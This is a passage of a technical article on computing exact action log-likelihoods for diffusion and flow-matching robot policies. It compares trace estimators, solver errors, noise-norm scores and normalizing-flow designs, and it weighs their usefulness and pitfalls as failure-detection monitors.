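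Liu and colleagues reduce the variance with a newer estimator called Hutch++. It uses some of its Jacobian products to find the few directions in which J stretches or compresses space the most, computes the trace exactly within those directions, and uses random probes only for the remainder. This helps when a few directions dominate, which Liu and colleagues expect for high-dimensional data because such data usually vary along only a few dimensions. The same probably holds for action chunks, because neighbouring commands tend to vary together.

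If each diagonal entry in the 70-by-70 example is −1, the dominant direction is the one in which all 70 values rise or fall together. Removing it exactly would lower the standard deviation of a probe from 9.8 to 1.5. For matrices without negative eigenvalues, Hutch++ also guarantees a variance of at most 18/(m(m − 3)) times the squared trace with m products in total, compared with the older bound of 2/m times the squared trace. At 40 products this halves the bound on the standard deviation, but below 12 products the older bound is smaller. The guarantee doesn't cover a flow that compresses space in some directions and stretches it in others, as happens where a policy has to choose between two grasps. Liu and colleagues used Hutch++ to train models for time series and images, whereas a monitor would use it to score finished samples.

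Random probes save less computation on action chunks than on images. For D = 70, 40 probes per step require 400 products and leave an error of half a nat, whereas 700 products give the exact divergence. If the off-diagonal entries were also 0.1 for D = 350, an error of half a nat would require almost 1,000 probes per step, nearly three times as many products as the exact trace. Distant commands in a long chunk probably influence each other less than that, so fewer probes should be needed in practice. Still, at these sizes it makes sense to try the exact calculation first.

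### Ten Euler steps follow a different flow

The integral describes a flow with infinitely many steps, and robots typically use about ten. For a Gaussian target with one value, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, one can work out the difference exactly. The ideal velocity field is a straight line through zero:

v(x, s) = c(s) · x, with c(s) = (0.01s − (1 − s)) / ((1 − s)² + 0.01s²)

Since the slope doesn't depend on x, the divergence is c(s), and its integral from 0 to 1 is log 0.1, or −2.303. In ten Euler steps, the policy evaluates c at s = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9. The average of these values, −2.305, is the estimate of the integral, and it looks almost exact.

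The error in the actions is larger. Each Euler step multiplies x by 1 + c(s)/10, and the ten factors fall from 0.90 to 0.50, with a product of 0.062. Starting from standard Gaussian noise, the ten-step policy therefore produces actions with a standard deviation of 0.062 instead of 0.1. The correct volume term for this policy is log 0.062, or −2.785. A monitor that sums the divergence along the policy's own steps would understate the log-density by 0.48 nats for each value. The error is 34 nats for 70 such independent values and 168 nats for 350.

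The error also varies between scenes because it depends on how narrow the distribution is. For a target with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same ten steps give 0.43, and the error is 0.05 nats per value, or 3.6 nats at D = 70. The summed divergence therefore understates how much more concentrated the policy is in the first scene than in the second.

A finer solver makes this error small, but it gives the density of a different policy. With 100 steps, the summed divergence and the true volume term differ by only 0.036 nats per value. The result is the density of a policy that takes 100 steps, whereas the robot's policy takes ten. The ten-step policy's density can be higher or lower than the ideal flow's. At the centre of the distribution, its log-density is 1.9 nats, compared with 1.4 for the ideal flow. For an action 0.2 away from the centre, it is −3.4, compared with −0.6. Song and colleagues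 avoided this problem by using an adaptive solver both to generate and to score their images, with steps adjusted to meet an error tolerance of 0.00001.

Working backwards with coarse steps adds a further error. In the example, the noise z = 1 becomes the action 0.062. If a program starts from that action and takes ten Euler steps in the opposite direction, it arrives at 0.38 instead of 1, because each backward step uses the velocity at the opposite end of the interval from the forward step. To score a given chunk accurately, a program must either take smaller steps or solve an equation at each step to find where the forward step would have started.

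Zhang and colleagues mention both the random error of the probes and the error of large steps among their reasons for using path densities in ReinFlow. They consider the second a critical limitation for robots, which need fast inference. Sun and Tan make the same distinction between the continuous flow and the finite sampler, and write out the correct density for the latter. It uses the formula for a single step from above, without the small-step approximation:

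log p(a|o) = log N(z; 0, I) − Σₖ log |det(I + hJₖ)|

For an ordinary network, this needs the full Jacobian Jₖ at each step, but computing the exact trace from D products already gives all its entries. The determinant of a 350-by-350 matrix then takes about 29 million additional operations, far fewer than one pass through a network with hundreds of millions of parameters. At action-chunk sizes, one can therefore eliminate the Euler error with almost no extra computation. This doesn't combine well with random probes, because they estimate the trace, and turning traces into a log-determinant requires a series with further Jacobian products for each term.

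Sun and Tan also note that a finite Euler step need not be invertible. If two different noise samples lead to the same chunk, its density is the sum of two contributions, and a program that follows one path counts only one of them. Jutras-Dubé and colleagues point out that two networks trained to replace many small steps with one large step can send a starting point to the same place but stretch the space around it differently. Training on the end positions alone doesn't control this volume change, so they add a loss that makes the volume change of a large step agree with the total over smaller steps. The evidence bound is also unreliable when there are few steps. In a one-dimensional example with a single step, Jutras-Dubé and colleagues found that the usual approximation to the reverse step had a variance wrong by a factor of almost 50, which loosened the bound by about 40 nats.

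Values that barely vary make the log-likelihood depend on where the integral stops. If every demonstration keeps the gripper closed throughout the chunk, the ideal density of that command is infinite, and its contribution to the divergence, −1/(1 − s), grows without limit as s approaches 1. Stopping the integral at s = 0.999 adds 6.9 nats to the log-likelihood for each such value, and stopping at 0.99999 adds 11.5. With 50 gripper commands in a chunk, the choice between them changes the result by 230 nats. Song and colleagues stop slightly before the finished image for numerical stability, and found that stopping closer to it generally gave better likelihoods. On a robot, the same command might be constant in one scene and variable in another, so the scores of two scenes can be hard to compare even with a fixed stopping point.

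### Policies that add noise while sampling

The DDPM sampler and the probability flow ODE share the same densities only if the network supplies the true ∇log p. A trained network only approximates it, so the two samplers generally produce different distributions. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (Ranganath and Singhal, 2026) describes likelihoods from the ODE as typically approximate because both the network and the numerical solution are approximate. The network's error matters less to a monitor when a flow-matching policy adds no noise during sampling, because the learned velocity field defines the policy and an error in the field changes the actions and their computed density together.

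In the Gaussian example, suppose the noising process adds noise without rescaling the actions, raising the variance from 0.01 to 1, and the network's estimate of ∇log p is 10 percent too large everywhere. In the limit of very small steps, the ODE then produces actions with a standard deviation of 0.079. The sampler with fresh noise gives 0.091, because the new noise partly corrects errors from earlier steps. The average log-densities of the two distributions differ by 0.14 nats per value, or almost 10 nats at D = 70. For a policy that samples with fresh noise, even a perfect ODE solver with an exact trace would therefore return the density of the wrong distribution.

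Image generation shows signs of this difference. Song and colleagues report that samples from the ODE usually have a worse Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, unless a corrector step follows. With 1,000 steps and one type of noising process, the distance was 15.4 for the ODE and 5.0 for the usual sampler. With the type of noising that DDPM uses, the distances were much closer, at 3.6 and 3.2. Part of the difference comes from using a finite number of steps, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the network's errors.

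Song and colleagues also compared the ODE likelihood with the evidence bound for the same DDPM image model. The bound put the negative log-likelihood at no more than 3.75 bits per colour value, and the ODE gave 3.28. Over the 3,072 values of a small image, the difference is about 1,000 nats. They attribute the improvement to their likelihoods being exact. However, the bound was computed on whole-number colour values, while the ODE calculation first added a little random noise to them, and the two figures describe different samplers. The difference is therefore only a rough guide to the gap between the bound and the likelihood.

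### How practical the calculation is for a robot

Song and colleagues repeated their likelihood calculation five times on test images from the same small-image dataset, and each image had 3,072 values, almost nine times as many as SmolVLA's chunk of 350. Offline evaluation of robot policies should therefore be feasible. Chi and colleagues' policy needed about 10 milliseconds for each denoising pass. If a Jacobian product took as long, 3,500 of them in sequence would take 35 seconds, and a researcher could score 1,000 recorded chunks in less than ten hours on a single graphics card.

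The Jacobian products can also run in parallel, because the program has all ten intermediate points once the policy has generated a chunk. The 3,500 products would fit into seven batches of 512, the number of noised chunks that Diff-DAgger evaluates in one batch. In a model such as π0, the observation stays fixed while the chunk changes, so the program would have to differentiate only the action expert, not the much larger vision-language model. The seven batches would still take longer than Diff-DAgger's single batch, since each entry is a Jacobian product through what may be a much larger network.

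The calculation is more demanding for reinforcement learning than for a monitor. As *FLAG* explains, a learning algorithm must also differentiate the log-likelihood, which means differentiating through the whole path and computing second derivatives of the network. A monitor needs only the value, but it needs it before the arm moves at every decision, so any time spent computing it slows the robot's reactions. At D = 70, with 700 products, good hardware could perhaps do this fast enough for a slow robot. At D = 350, this looks difficult without giving up accuracy, and for policies that also generate future images, Römer and colleagues' objection clearly holds.

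These are estimates, because published likelihoods of this kind are hard to find for standard robot policies. Sun and Tan compute exact action densities for a robot policy, but with a network they designed for the purpose. They also cite a 2025 reinforcement-learning method that tracks the density of a flow through its divergence. A useful first experiment would be to score recorded chunks from a policy such as SmolVLA offline, once with the trace and once with the full determinant, and measure how much the results differ from scene to scene.

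Almost all of the computation goes into the volume term. The other term, the log-density of the starting noise, requires no network evaluation for a chunk that the policy has just generated.

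## Avoiding the volume term: dropping it, or designing a network that makes it cheap

For such a chunk, this easily computed term is also useless as a warning signal, because the program draws the noise from the same standard Gaussian in every scene. Only the volume term contains information about the scene. With D = 70, the squared length of the noise vector is about 70, give or take 12, whether the camera shows a familiar mug or a container that appears in no demonstration.

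Running a trained flow backwards from an input it did not generate, such as an observation or an action chunk proposed by another program, may give a noise vector much longer than a typical Gaussian draw. A monitor can use the vector's squared length as a score and leave out the volume term. The alternative is to keep the term and build the policy from parts whose effect on volume is easy to compute.

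### Mapping an observation back to noise

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, introduced a score of the first type, logpZO, as part of a failure detector called FAIL-Detect. It evaluates observations, not actions. Each observation is a vector that joins the robot's state to image features from the policy's own encoder. Xu and colleagues train a second flow, separate from the policy, between Gaussian noise and the observations in successful demonstrations. For a new observation, the program takes a single step from the data towards the noise and squares the length of the result:

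ẑ = o − v(o, 1), score = ‖ẑ‖²

(Their flow time runs the other way, so they add the velocity.) They argue that ẑ resembles a draw from a standard Gaussian if the observation is familiar, so a ẑ with a large norm indicates an unlikely observation.

This argument works for a path of many small steps, but not for a single step. At s = 1, the network learns the average of o − z over all the noise vectors z that training pairs with o. Training draws the noise independently of the observation, so z averages to zero and a perfect network returns v(o, 1) = o. The estimate ẑ is then zero. In the simplest simulated tasks, an observation has 274 values, so a real Gaussian draw would have a squared length of about 274. If the observations have a smooth density, the ideal estimate is zero for both rare and common observations, so the score would not distinguish them.

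The useful signal therefore probably comes from the network's errors. At s = 1, the network was trained to reproduce its own input on successful demonstrations, and it is likely to do this less accurately on other inputs. This makes logpZO similar to random network distillation (RND), another score in the comparison. RND trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar data and uses the copying error as the score. Xu and colleagues found that logpZO and RND performed best overall, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

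Xu and colleagues also tested a full-density variant, which computes log p(o) from the same kind of flow, including the divergence integral. The integral takes a lot of computation because observations can have many more values than action chunks. For a two-armed robot that wipes up a spill, the observation has 6,732 values and the chunk 320, so the exact trace over ten steps would take 67,320 Jacobian products. They expected logpZO to do better because it avoids this integral, which is hard to estimate. It did rank higher overall, but the difference can't be attributed to the volume term alone, because logpZO also replaces the whole path with one step.

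Neither score is a substitute for p(a|o). logpZO doesn't take the action as an input, so it doesn't change if the policy draws a chunk from the gap between two grasps of a familiar mug. An unfamiliar tablecloth might raise the score even if the policy still grasps the mug correctly. Xu and colleagues also observed that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

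### Mapping an action chunk back to noise

Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates*, apply a similar score to actions. In their system, GLOVES, an existing agent proposes an action chunk, and a smaller flow checks the chunk before the robot executes it. The agent can be a large vision-language-action model or a program that a language model wrote. The smaller flow has learned from expert demonstrations which actions suit which images. If the chunk looks ordinary, it passes unchanged, and otherwise the system edits it towards expert behaviour. The score is the squared length of

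ẑ = a − v(a, 1, o)

To set the threshold, Sun and colleagues compute the scores of 500 expert examples that they kept out of training. For a new chunk, they count how many of these scores are at least as high as the chunk's, add one and divide by 501. The system intervenes if the result, known as a conformal p-value, is at most 0.005, which happens when no more than one of the 500 expert examples scores at least as high as the chunk.

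Their main test used three simulated tasks: steering between pillars, placing a can and entering a code on a keypad. A nearly perfect agent proposed the chunks, and the researchers altered some of them in one of four ways. Each combination of task and alteration had 250 clean and 250 altered chunks. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a random altered chunk scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

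| Alteration | Altered chunks flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on every value | 100% | 1.000 |
| All values multiplied by a constant | 93% | 0.988 |
| A constant added to one action dimension | 76% | 0.983 |
| Previous chunk repeated | 34% | 0.780 |

The score flagged only 0.3 percent of the clean chunks. About two thirds of the misses were repeated chunks, but Sun and colleagues point out that a repeated chunk may still suit the new image. The 34 percent is hard to interpret because the labels record whether someone altered a chunk, not whether the alteration would have caused a failure.

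The experiments used a midpoint step instead of the plain step in the formula. The program first moves halfway towards the noise, evaluates the velocity there, and uses this velocity for the full step. Unlike the plain step, this gives useful values even with a perfect network. For a single action value with a Gaussian distribution, mean m and standard deviation σ, the ideal velocity field gives

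ẑ = 2(a − m) / (1 + σ²)

while the true noise is (a − m)/σ. If σ is small, the midpoint score is therefore about four times the squared distance from the average expert action, almost regardless of how much the experts vary. For an action two standard deviations from the mean, the true squared noise is always 4. The midpoint score is 0.16 for σ = 0.1 and 2.56 for σ = 0.5, so with a single threshold the monitor is much more tolerant of unusual actions in scenes where the experts were precise.

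Taking more steps brings ẑ closer to the true noise, but fifty steps detected altered chunks no better than five. Going from one step to five raised the share of altered chunks flagged from 76 to 85 percent and the AUROC from 0.938 to 0.957. With fifty steps, the figures were 82 percent and 0.954. Scoring a chunk took 0.36 milliseconds with one step, 0.63 with five and 3.4 with fifty.

GLOVES also improved the agents' performance. On a real arm, one of its two editing methods raised the number of successful charger insertions from 18 to 40 out of 40 attempts. But such gains mostly reflect the quality of the corrections, because in the simulated tests with altered chunks, editing every chunk and editing only the flagged ones gave average success rates less than four percentage points apart for each task and editing method.

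### What the missing volume term can hide

Suppose two actions start from equally long noise vectors, but the flow stretches the space around one of them ten times more in a single direction. The density at that action is ten times lower, so its log-density is lower by log 10, or 2.3 nats. A score based on the length of the noise vector is the same for both actions. If the extra stretch occurs in ten of the 70 directions, this score misses a difference of 23 nats.

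Dropping the volume term can help when the good actions form a single cluster. If every demonstrator grasps the mug from the right, the true noise is the command's distance from the mean in standard deviations, which is 0.4 for a command of 5.2 cm and −4 for one of 3 cm. The squared length of the noise has the same meaning in a scene where the demonstrators varied more, whereas the log-density is lower there for the same number of standard deviations because the distribution is wider.

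With grasps on both sides of the mug, the score fails badly. The path that drives the gripper into the centre of the mug starts at z = 0, so its noise vector has a squared length of zero, the lowest possible value. The path to the correct grasp at 5 cm starts at z = 0.67, which gives 0.45. A monitor that raises an alarm at long noise vectors would therefore rate that first path as the most ordinary action, because only the volume term shows how improbable the collision is.

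Sun and colleagues' experiments don't show how often this happens in practice. Their expert flow isn't given the robot's goal, so the same image can have several separate clusters of good actions. They tested the score on a two-dimensional checkerboard with eight occupied squares, but they conditioned the flow on the square, so it only had to model one cluster at a time. If Pan and colleagues are right that small demonstration sets rarely contain conflicting actions for nearly the same scene, gaps may be uncommon for a policy that is given its goal. They should be more common for a checker without the goal as an input.

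### A policy whose Jacobian is triangular

PrT-Flow, the invertible policy by Sun and Tan, keeps the volume term and makes it easy to compute. It generates a chunk in several steps, as a flow-matching policy does, but in each step, the change in a value can depend only on that value, the values before it, the time and the observation. Each value passes through an increasing function, so the step is invertible.

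Here is an example with three values, using straight lines where PrT-Flow uses flexible curves called splines:

w₁ = 0.5 y₁
w₂ = 0.8 y₂ + y₁²
w₃ = (1 + y₂²) y₃

At y = (1, 0.5, 2), the Jacobian is

```
0.5   0     0
2     0.8   0
0     2     1.25
```

All entries above the diagonal are zero because no output depends on a later input. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, here 0.5 · 0.8 · 1.25 = 0.5, so the step halves the volume and doubles the density. The entries below the diagonal don't affect the determinant, no matter how complicated the network that produces them is. A Transformer sets the shape of each spline from the preceding values, and the spline's slope has a formula, so the program doesn't have to differentiate through the Transformer to compute the determinant.

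One triangular transformation would be too restrictive, because the first value could never respond to the others. PrT-Flow therefore rotates the chunk before each transformation and rotates it back afterwards. A rotation doesn't change volume. Each step contains four such transformations with different learned rotations, so information can flow between all values. Finally, the policy applies the function tanh, which squeezes every value into the robot's limits of −1 and 1. The log-density is

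log p(a|o) = log N(z; 0, I) − Σ log(slopes) − Σⱼ log(1 − aⱼ²)

where the first sum runs over all values, transformations and steps, and the last term corrects for the squeezing. If the example is the entire policy and y is the starting noise, the three terms contribute −5.38, +0.69 and +5.40 nats, which gives a log-density of 0.71. The final commands are 0.46, 0.89 and 0.99. The command closest to its limit contributes 3.6 of the 5.40 nats.

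A demonstrated command at the limit of exactly 1 would have an infinite value before squeezing, so Sun and Tan replace it with 0.999999 in training. The correction is 13.1 nats at that value and would be 10.8 at 0.99999. For a gripper that stays fully closed, the reported log-density could therefore depend on this choice, much as it depends on the stopping point in the differential equation.

Sun and Tan train the network on the finite steps the robot will take, not on the velocity of an ideal continuous flow. On Lift, a simulated task in which an arm grasps and lifts a cube, their policy succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. An otherwise identical policy trained on the velocity at zero step size succeeded in 33. In a separate pair of runs, fixing the rotations at random values instead of learning them also reduced the successes from 49 to 33.

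In the main comparison on Lift, PrT-Flow and a DDPM policy both succeeded in 96 percent of 50 attempts. In the other benchmark, OGBench Cube-Triple, a robot must arrange three cubes, and the policy kept learning by trial and reward after training on recorded data. PrT-Flow again reached 96 percent, while Flow-G, a version of SAC Flow, reached 92 percent with little sampling noise and 50 percent with five times as much.

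The difference between 48 and 46 successes is too small to show that PrT-Flow is better, and the less noisy Flow-G had a slightly higher average reward in the final evaluation. PrT-Flow learned faster, though, with 68 percent success halfway through online training compared with 38 percent. The results show that the restrictions needn't prevent good control on tasks of this size. Both tasks use a compact description of the simulated state instead of camera images, and the chunks have only 28 and 25 dimensions. Sun and Tan leave longer chunks, camera input and real robots to future work.

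For a monitor, the main advantage is that the density is that of the exact sampler the robot runs, with no random probes or Euler error. Scoring a fresh chunk adds little work because the program collects the slopes while it generates the chunk. Scoring an existing chunk, such as the rest of an old plan, is slower because the program must recover each value before it can work out the spline for the next. On Lift, sampling takes 64 Transformer passes, four in each of 16 steps. Recovering the values one at a time would take 28 times as many, or 1,792, although the program could reuse some of the computation.

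The larger obstacle is that a developer can't add a triangular structure to a trained policy. The velocity networks in models such as π0 or SmolVLA lack it, so the developer would have to replace the action expert and train the new one. They could train it on action chunks sampled from the old policy, but its density would only approximate the old policy's.

### Other invertible policies

PrT-Flow is a normalizing flow, a type of model that turns noise into data through invertible layers whose determinants are easy to compute. A common choice is the coupling layer, which leaves half of the values unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for each value in the other half, so its determinant is the product of the scales. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), which applies a normalizing flow to reinforcement learning from recorded data, gives the heavy computation needed for exact likelihoods as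 one reason diffusion and flow-matching policies need special training methods.

Such policies have also worked on real robots. *SERNF* (2026) uses one to generate action chunks for a robot hand on an arm, in tasks such as retrieving scissors and cutting tape. Its network returns the log-likelihood whether it is turning noise into actions or actions into noise. *NFPO* (2026) trains a normalizing-flow policy with reinforcement learning and transfers it to real robot tasks.

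GenPO++ follows a different approach that keeps an ordinary velocity network. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GenPO++*, change the sampler so that it remembers the previous partly denoised chunk. With step size h and a fixed number κ, usually between 0 and 1, each step computes

x_next = (1 − κ)·x + κ·x_prev + (1 + κ)·h·v(x, s, o)

and the pair (x, x_prev) becomes (x_next, x). To reverse the step, the program evaluates the velocity at x, which it still has, and solves for x_prev. In the space of pairs, each step multiplies volumes by κ^D. This factor doesn't depend on the network, so the program needs no Jacobian products. An earlier version, GenPO, attached a dummy action of equal size to the real one, which doubled the dimension and still required Jacobians.

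Hu and colleagues use the density to compute the PPO ratio, which they call exact. But this density is for the final pair, and the robot executes only one half of it. Computing p(a|o) would require integrating over every previous chunk that could accompany a, which brings back an integral over D variables. For a freshly sampled pair, the log-density is that of the starting pair plus a constant. If the starting distribution is the same in every scene, this number depends only on the random draw, just like the path density of a standard DDPM. GenPO++ can therefore help fine-tune a pretrained policy, but its likelihood would be a poor warning that the policy is uncertain.

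### Exact densities in monitors

One policy already uses its exact likelihood while the robot runs. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Bi-manual Visuomotor Policy* (2025) describes a controller for two arms that generates a batch of candidate trajectories and executes the one with the highest likelihood. It can also start from one candidate and adjust it to raise its likelihood. Both methods choose or improve an action, but neither flags when all the candidates are bad. *NFPO* mentions using the log-probability to interpret policies, but only as future work.

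Researchers have built alarms that use exact densities by giving the monitor its own normalizing flow. In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025) studied a swarm of robots that spread out to watch over an area. A hostile robot can push the others away from a region by moving towards it. They trained a flow on simulations of normal behaviour to estimate how probable a motion is, given the shape of the area and the positions of the other robots. With the best decision rule, the monitor identified at least 80 percent of each of five types of hostile robot and wrongly flagged fewer than 5 percent of the normal ones. Experiments with real robots gave similar results.

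This is good evidence that a conditional density of actions can work as an alarm, though for motions in a plane rather than chunks of 70 or 350 values. The density also describes normal behaviour in general, not what a particular policy has learned. *RC-NF* (2026) applies a normalizing flow to robot manipulation and uses the negative log-likelihood, including the volume term, as its anomaly score. But it scores the arrangement of the robot and objects, not the commands the policy is about to send.

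It is hard to find a published test that uses a policy's own exact action density to trigger a failure alarm. PrT-Flow would be a convenient place to start, since its code is public and its sampler already computes the density. But the policy failed in only 2 of 50 attempts on Lift, so the test would need harder or unfamiliar scenes to produce enough failures.

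## What an exact likelihood would and would not tell a monitor

Suppose a monitor could obtain the exact log p(a|o) of any action chunk without extra computation. For policies that add noise while sampling, this may be more realistic than the number of Jacobian products suggests. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, derived a running estimate of the log-density that uses only the fresh noise of each step and the gradient ∇log p, which the network already supplies. They tested it on two models of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Over 512 generated images per model, its correlation with the log-likelihood from the probability flow ODE was 0.996 and 0.999. The estimate is too high on average, and its derivation assumes very small steps, so it might be less accurate for a robot policy that takes ten large ones.

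### Several valid actions

An exact likelihood gives a sensible measure of uncertainty when several actions are valid. If a policy divides its samples equally among K well-separated modes of the same shape, the density within each mode is K times lower than with a single mode, so the entropy is higher by log K. The second grasp of the mug therefore added only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the variance grows with the distance between the grasps.

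Römer and colleagues, who developed FIPER, point out that the choices in demonstrations are usually discrete, such as which object to pick up first or on which side to pass an obstacle. Each sampled action should then clearly belong to one of the options, and a blurred distribution is a sign of trouble. Variance can't distinguish a blurred distribution from one with clearly separate options. A policy that spread its commands evenly over 17.4 cm would have the same variance as the two sharp grasps, but an entropy of 2.86 nats instead of 1.42.

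An approximate entropy can lose this advantage. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer et al., 2026) describes a simulated task in which a robot has to put two moka pots on a stove and may start with either. An existing entropy score, which uses the covariance of sampled chunks, was much higher on this task than on the others, although both orders are valid. In the mug example, a Gaussian with the same variance as the two grasps has an entropy of 3.03 nats, and that entropy keeps growing as the grasps move apart. Part of the rise on the moka-pot task may therefore come from the approximation.

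### Precise movements score high

The log-density depends much more on how tightly the actions cluster than on how many options there are. If all D values in a chunk are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, a typical chunk has a log-density of

−D · (log σ + 1.42)

For a Gaussian with D = 70 independent dimensions, each with standard deviation σ, the average log-likelihood of its own samples is 62 nats at σ = 0.1 and 223 nats at σ = 0.01. Reducing σ tenfold raises the log-likelihood by 161 nats, or by 806 nats for D = 350. Demonstrators move almost identically when they plug in a charger, but take many different routes across an empty table. Inserting the plug will therefore have a high log-likelihood and the free movement a low one, even if a mistake during insertion would do more damage.

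A single threshold for both phases would be nearly useless. During the insertion, all 70 commands could lie almost 2.4 standard deviations from their means, which would practically never happen by chance, and the chunk's log-density would still be as high as that of an ordinary free movement. The monitor can correct for this by drawing fresh chunks for the same observation, for example 100, and comparing the chunk's log-density with their average log-density. In the Gaussian example with D = 70, a chunk's log-density has a standard deviation of about 5.9 nats, so the average over 100 chunks has a standard error of about 0.6 nats.

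Even with this correction, a single bad command can be hard to detect in a long chunk. A value five standard deviations from its mean lowers the log-density by about 12 nats. That is twice the ordinary variation at D = 70, but less than the 13 nats of ordinary variation at D = 350.

### Joint angles or hand positions

Some changes in how a program describes an action don't affect how actions rank by likelihood. Converting metres to millimetres lowers every action's log-density by the same amount, 6.9 nats for each coordinate converted. Replacing absolute positions with the differences between successive steps doesn't change the log-density, because the transformation's determinant is one.

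Converting joint angles to hand positions can change which of two actions looks more probable. Consider a two-joint arm that moves in a plane and always bends its elbow to the same side. The conversion multiplies small areas by L₁ · L₂ · sin θ, where L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two links and θ is the elbow's angle away from straight. This factor is 11.5 times smaller at θ = 5° than at 90°, so the conversion raises the log-density of the nearly straight pose by 2.4 nats relative to the bent one. If the bent pose's log-density is 1.5 nats higher in joint angles, it is 0.9 nats lower in hand positions. Over a chunk of ten actions at these angles, the shift is 24 nats. The conversion also raises the relative density of a pose that is hard to control, since a nearly straight arm may need large joint movements to move the hand slightly.

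The problem remains even when the model is perfect. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that a sound detector should flag the same points in any invertible coordinate system, and proves that density thresholds don't. Under mild conditions, some change of coordinates gives every point any chosen density. A change of coordinates can even make the density equal everywhere, so that it no longer distinguishes any two actions. A robot's designer is unlikely to choose such contrived coordinates, but joint angles and hand positions are both ordinary choices, and density can rank the same actions differently in each.

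A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the volume factor cancels, but someone has to choose the second density. Le Lan and Dinh describe this choice as an explicit guess about what anomalies look like.

### The most probable action is not a typical one

For a chunk of 70 independent standard Gaussian values, the density is highest when every value equals its average. The log-density there is −35 · log 2π, or about −64 nats. Away from that point, the log-density falls by half the squared distance. This drop averages 35 nats for a random chunk, so typical samples score around −99. A policy that samples from this distribution would produce a chunk with a log-density above −74 less than once in a hundred million draws.

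A monitor that flags log-densities below −117, three standard deviations under the typical value, would pass the average chunk. If the values are velocities and the demonstrators moved in various directions, the average is close to zero, and a robot that executed it would hardly move. The monitor would still give this chunk the best possible score, although the policy would never have sampled it.

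In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed a test that averages −log p over a batch of inputs and flags the batch if the average is too far above or below the model's entropy. They set the tolerance by resampling held-out data. Applied to single chunks, the test would flag the frozen robot, because its score is about six standard deviations above the typical one.

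But atypical actions are not always bad. If all demonstrators grasp from the right, the average of their movements may be a smoother grasp. Pan and colleagues found that averaging 64 sampled chunks hardly lowered success on Push-T. A two-sided test could therefore raise false alarms if a program averaged the samples before execution. Le Lan and Dinh also show that typicality, like a plain threshold, depends on the coordinates.

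### Unfamiliar images with high likelihoods

The typicality test was a response to the surprising finding that image models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10 photographs and then computed the likelihood of pictures of house numbers. The result was 3.46 bits per colour value for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, and over 3,072 values the difference is about 2,300 nats in favour of the house numbers. Two other types of model trained on the photographs also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood. A flow trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher likelihood.

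The volume term caused most of the difference. The density of the noise vector was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be. But a flow that changes volume equally for all images also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers. Only the noise density varies between images in such a flow, so dropping the volume term and scoring images by the length of the noise vector would have failed there as well.

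Researchers still disagree about the cause. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that typicality was the cause because the model trained on photographs never generated anything like a house number. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) summarises two rival explanations, one based on errors in the learned density and the other on low-level image features that dominate the likelihood and are similar across datasets. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that some energy-based models gave such outliers lower likelihoods, although the models' densities far from the training data could be inaccurate. The type of model therefore seems to matter, and geometry is probably not the whole explanation.

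The geometry explains how a model can assign a high density to something it never generates. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a three-dimensional model of two clouds of points, a common one shaped like a thin sheet and a rare one shaped like a thin thread. If both are one ten-thousandth as thick as they are long, and one sample in a thousand comes from the thread, the density at the centre of the thread is ten times that at the centre of the sheet. Simple data resemble the thread because they vary in fewer directions. Kamkari and colleagues found the effect in diffusion models too, and propose accepting an input only if its likelihood and the estimated number of directions in which data vary around it are both high.

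A robot's commands could easily contain such a thread. Suppose the demonstrators paused in one of every thousand attempts, and commands during a pause vary a tenth as much as other commands. For D = 70, a typical pause then has a log-density 154 nats higher than ordinary movement. The tighter spread adds 161 nats, and the rarity of pauses subtracts log 1000, or about 7. A likelihood monitor would therefore rate an unexpected pause as more normal than ordinary movement.

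Karczewski and colleagues steered a CIFAR-10 model towards high-density images at each noise level and compared the results with 512 ordinary samples, none of which had a higher likelihood. The steered images were blurry. Models of larger images also produced cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained none. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and across 1,344 pictures with various amounts of blur, the log-likelihood had a 97 percent correlation with the amount of information in the picture, measured by compressed file size. If action chunks behave similarly, log p(a|o) will partly measure how simple a movement is, and a slow, smooth movement in the wrong direction may have a very high likelihood.

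### How far the image results apply to actions

The image models in these experiments estimate how probable a picture is. A diffusion policy takes the picture as given and estimates only the density of the action. The two quantities are related by

log p(o, a) = log p(o) + log p(a|o)

A policy learns only the last term. Because it doesn't model the probability of the image, it can't overrate an unfamiliar container the way the flow overrated house numbers, but it also can't give a low score just because the container is unfamiliar. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025), a study of scientific prediction, models inputs and predictions together with a diffusion model, so an unusual input can lower the score even when the prediction fits it well. Doing this for a robot would require a second model that also covers the camera images or features extracted from them.

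Action chunks have far fewer values than images, which probably makes the problem milder. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) traces the worst cases to models with convolutional networks or coupling layers and reports that reducing the dimension can considerably improve detection. A policy's action density also doesn't model pixels. But neighbouring commands are strongly related, as neighbouring pixels are, so simple patterns could still receive higher likelihoods.

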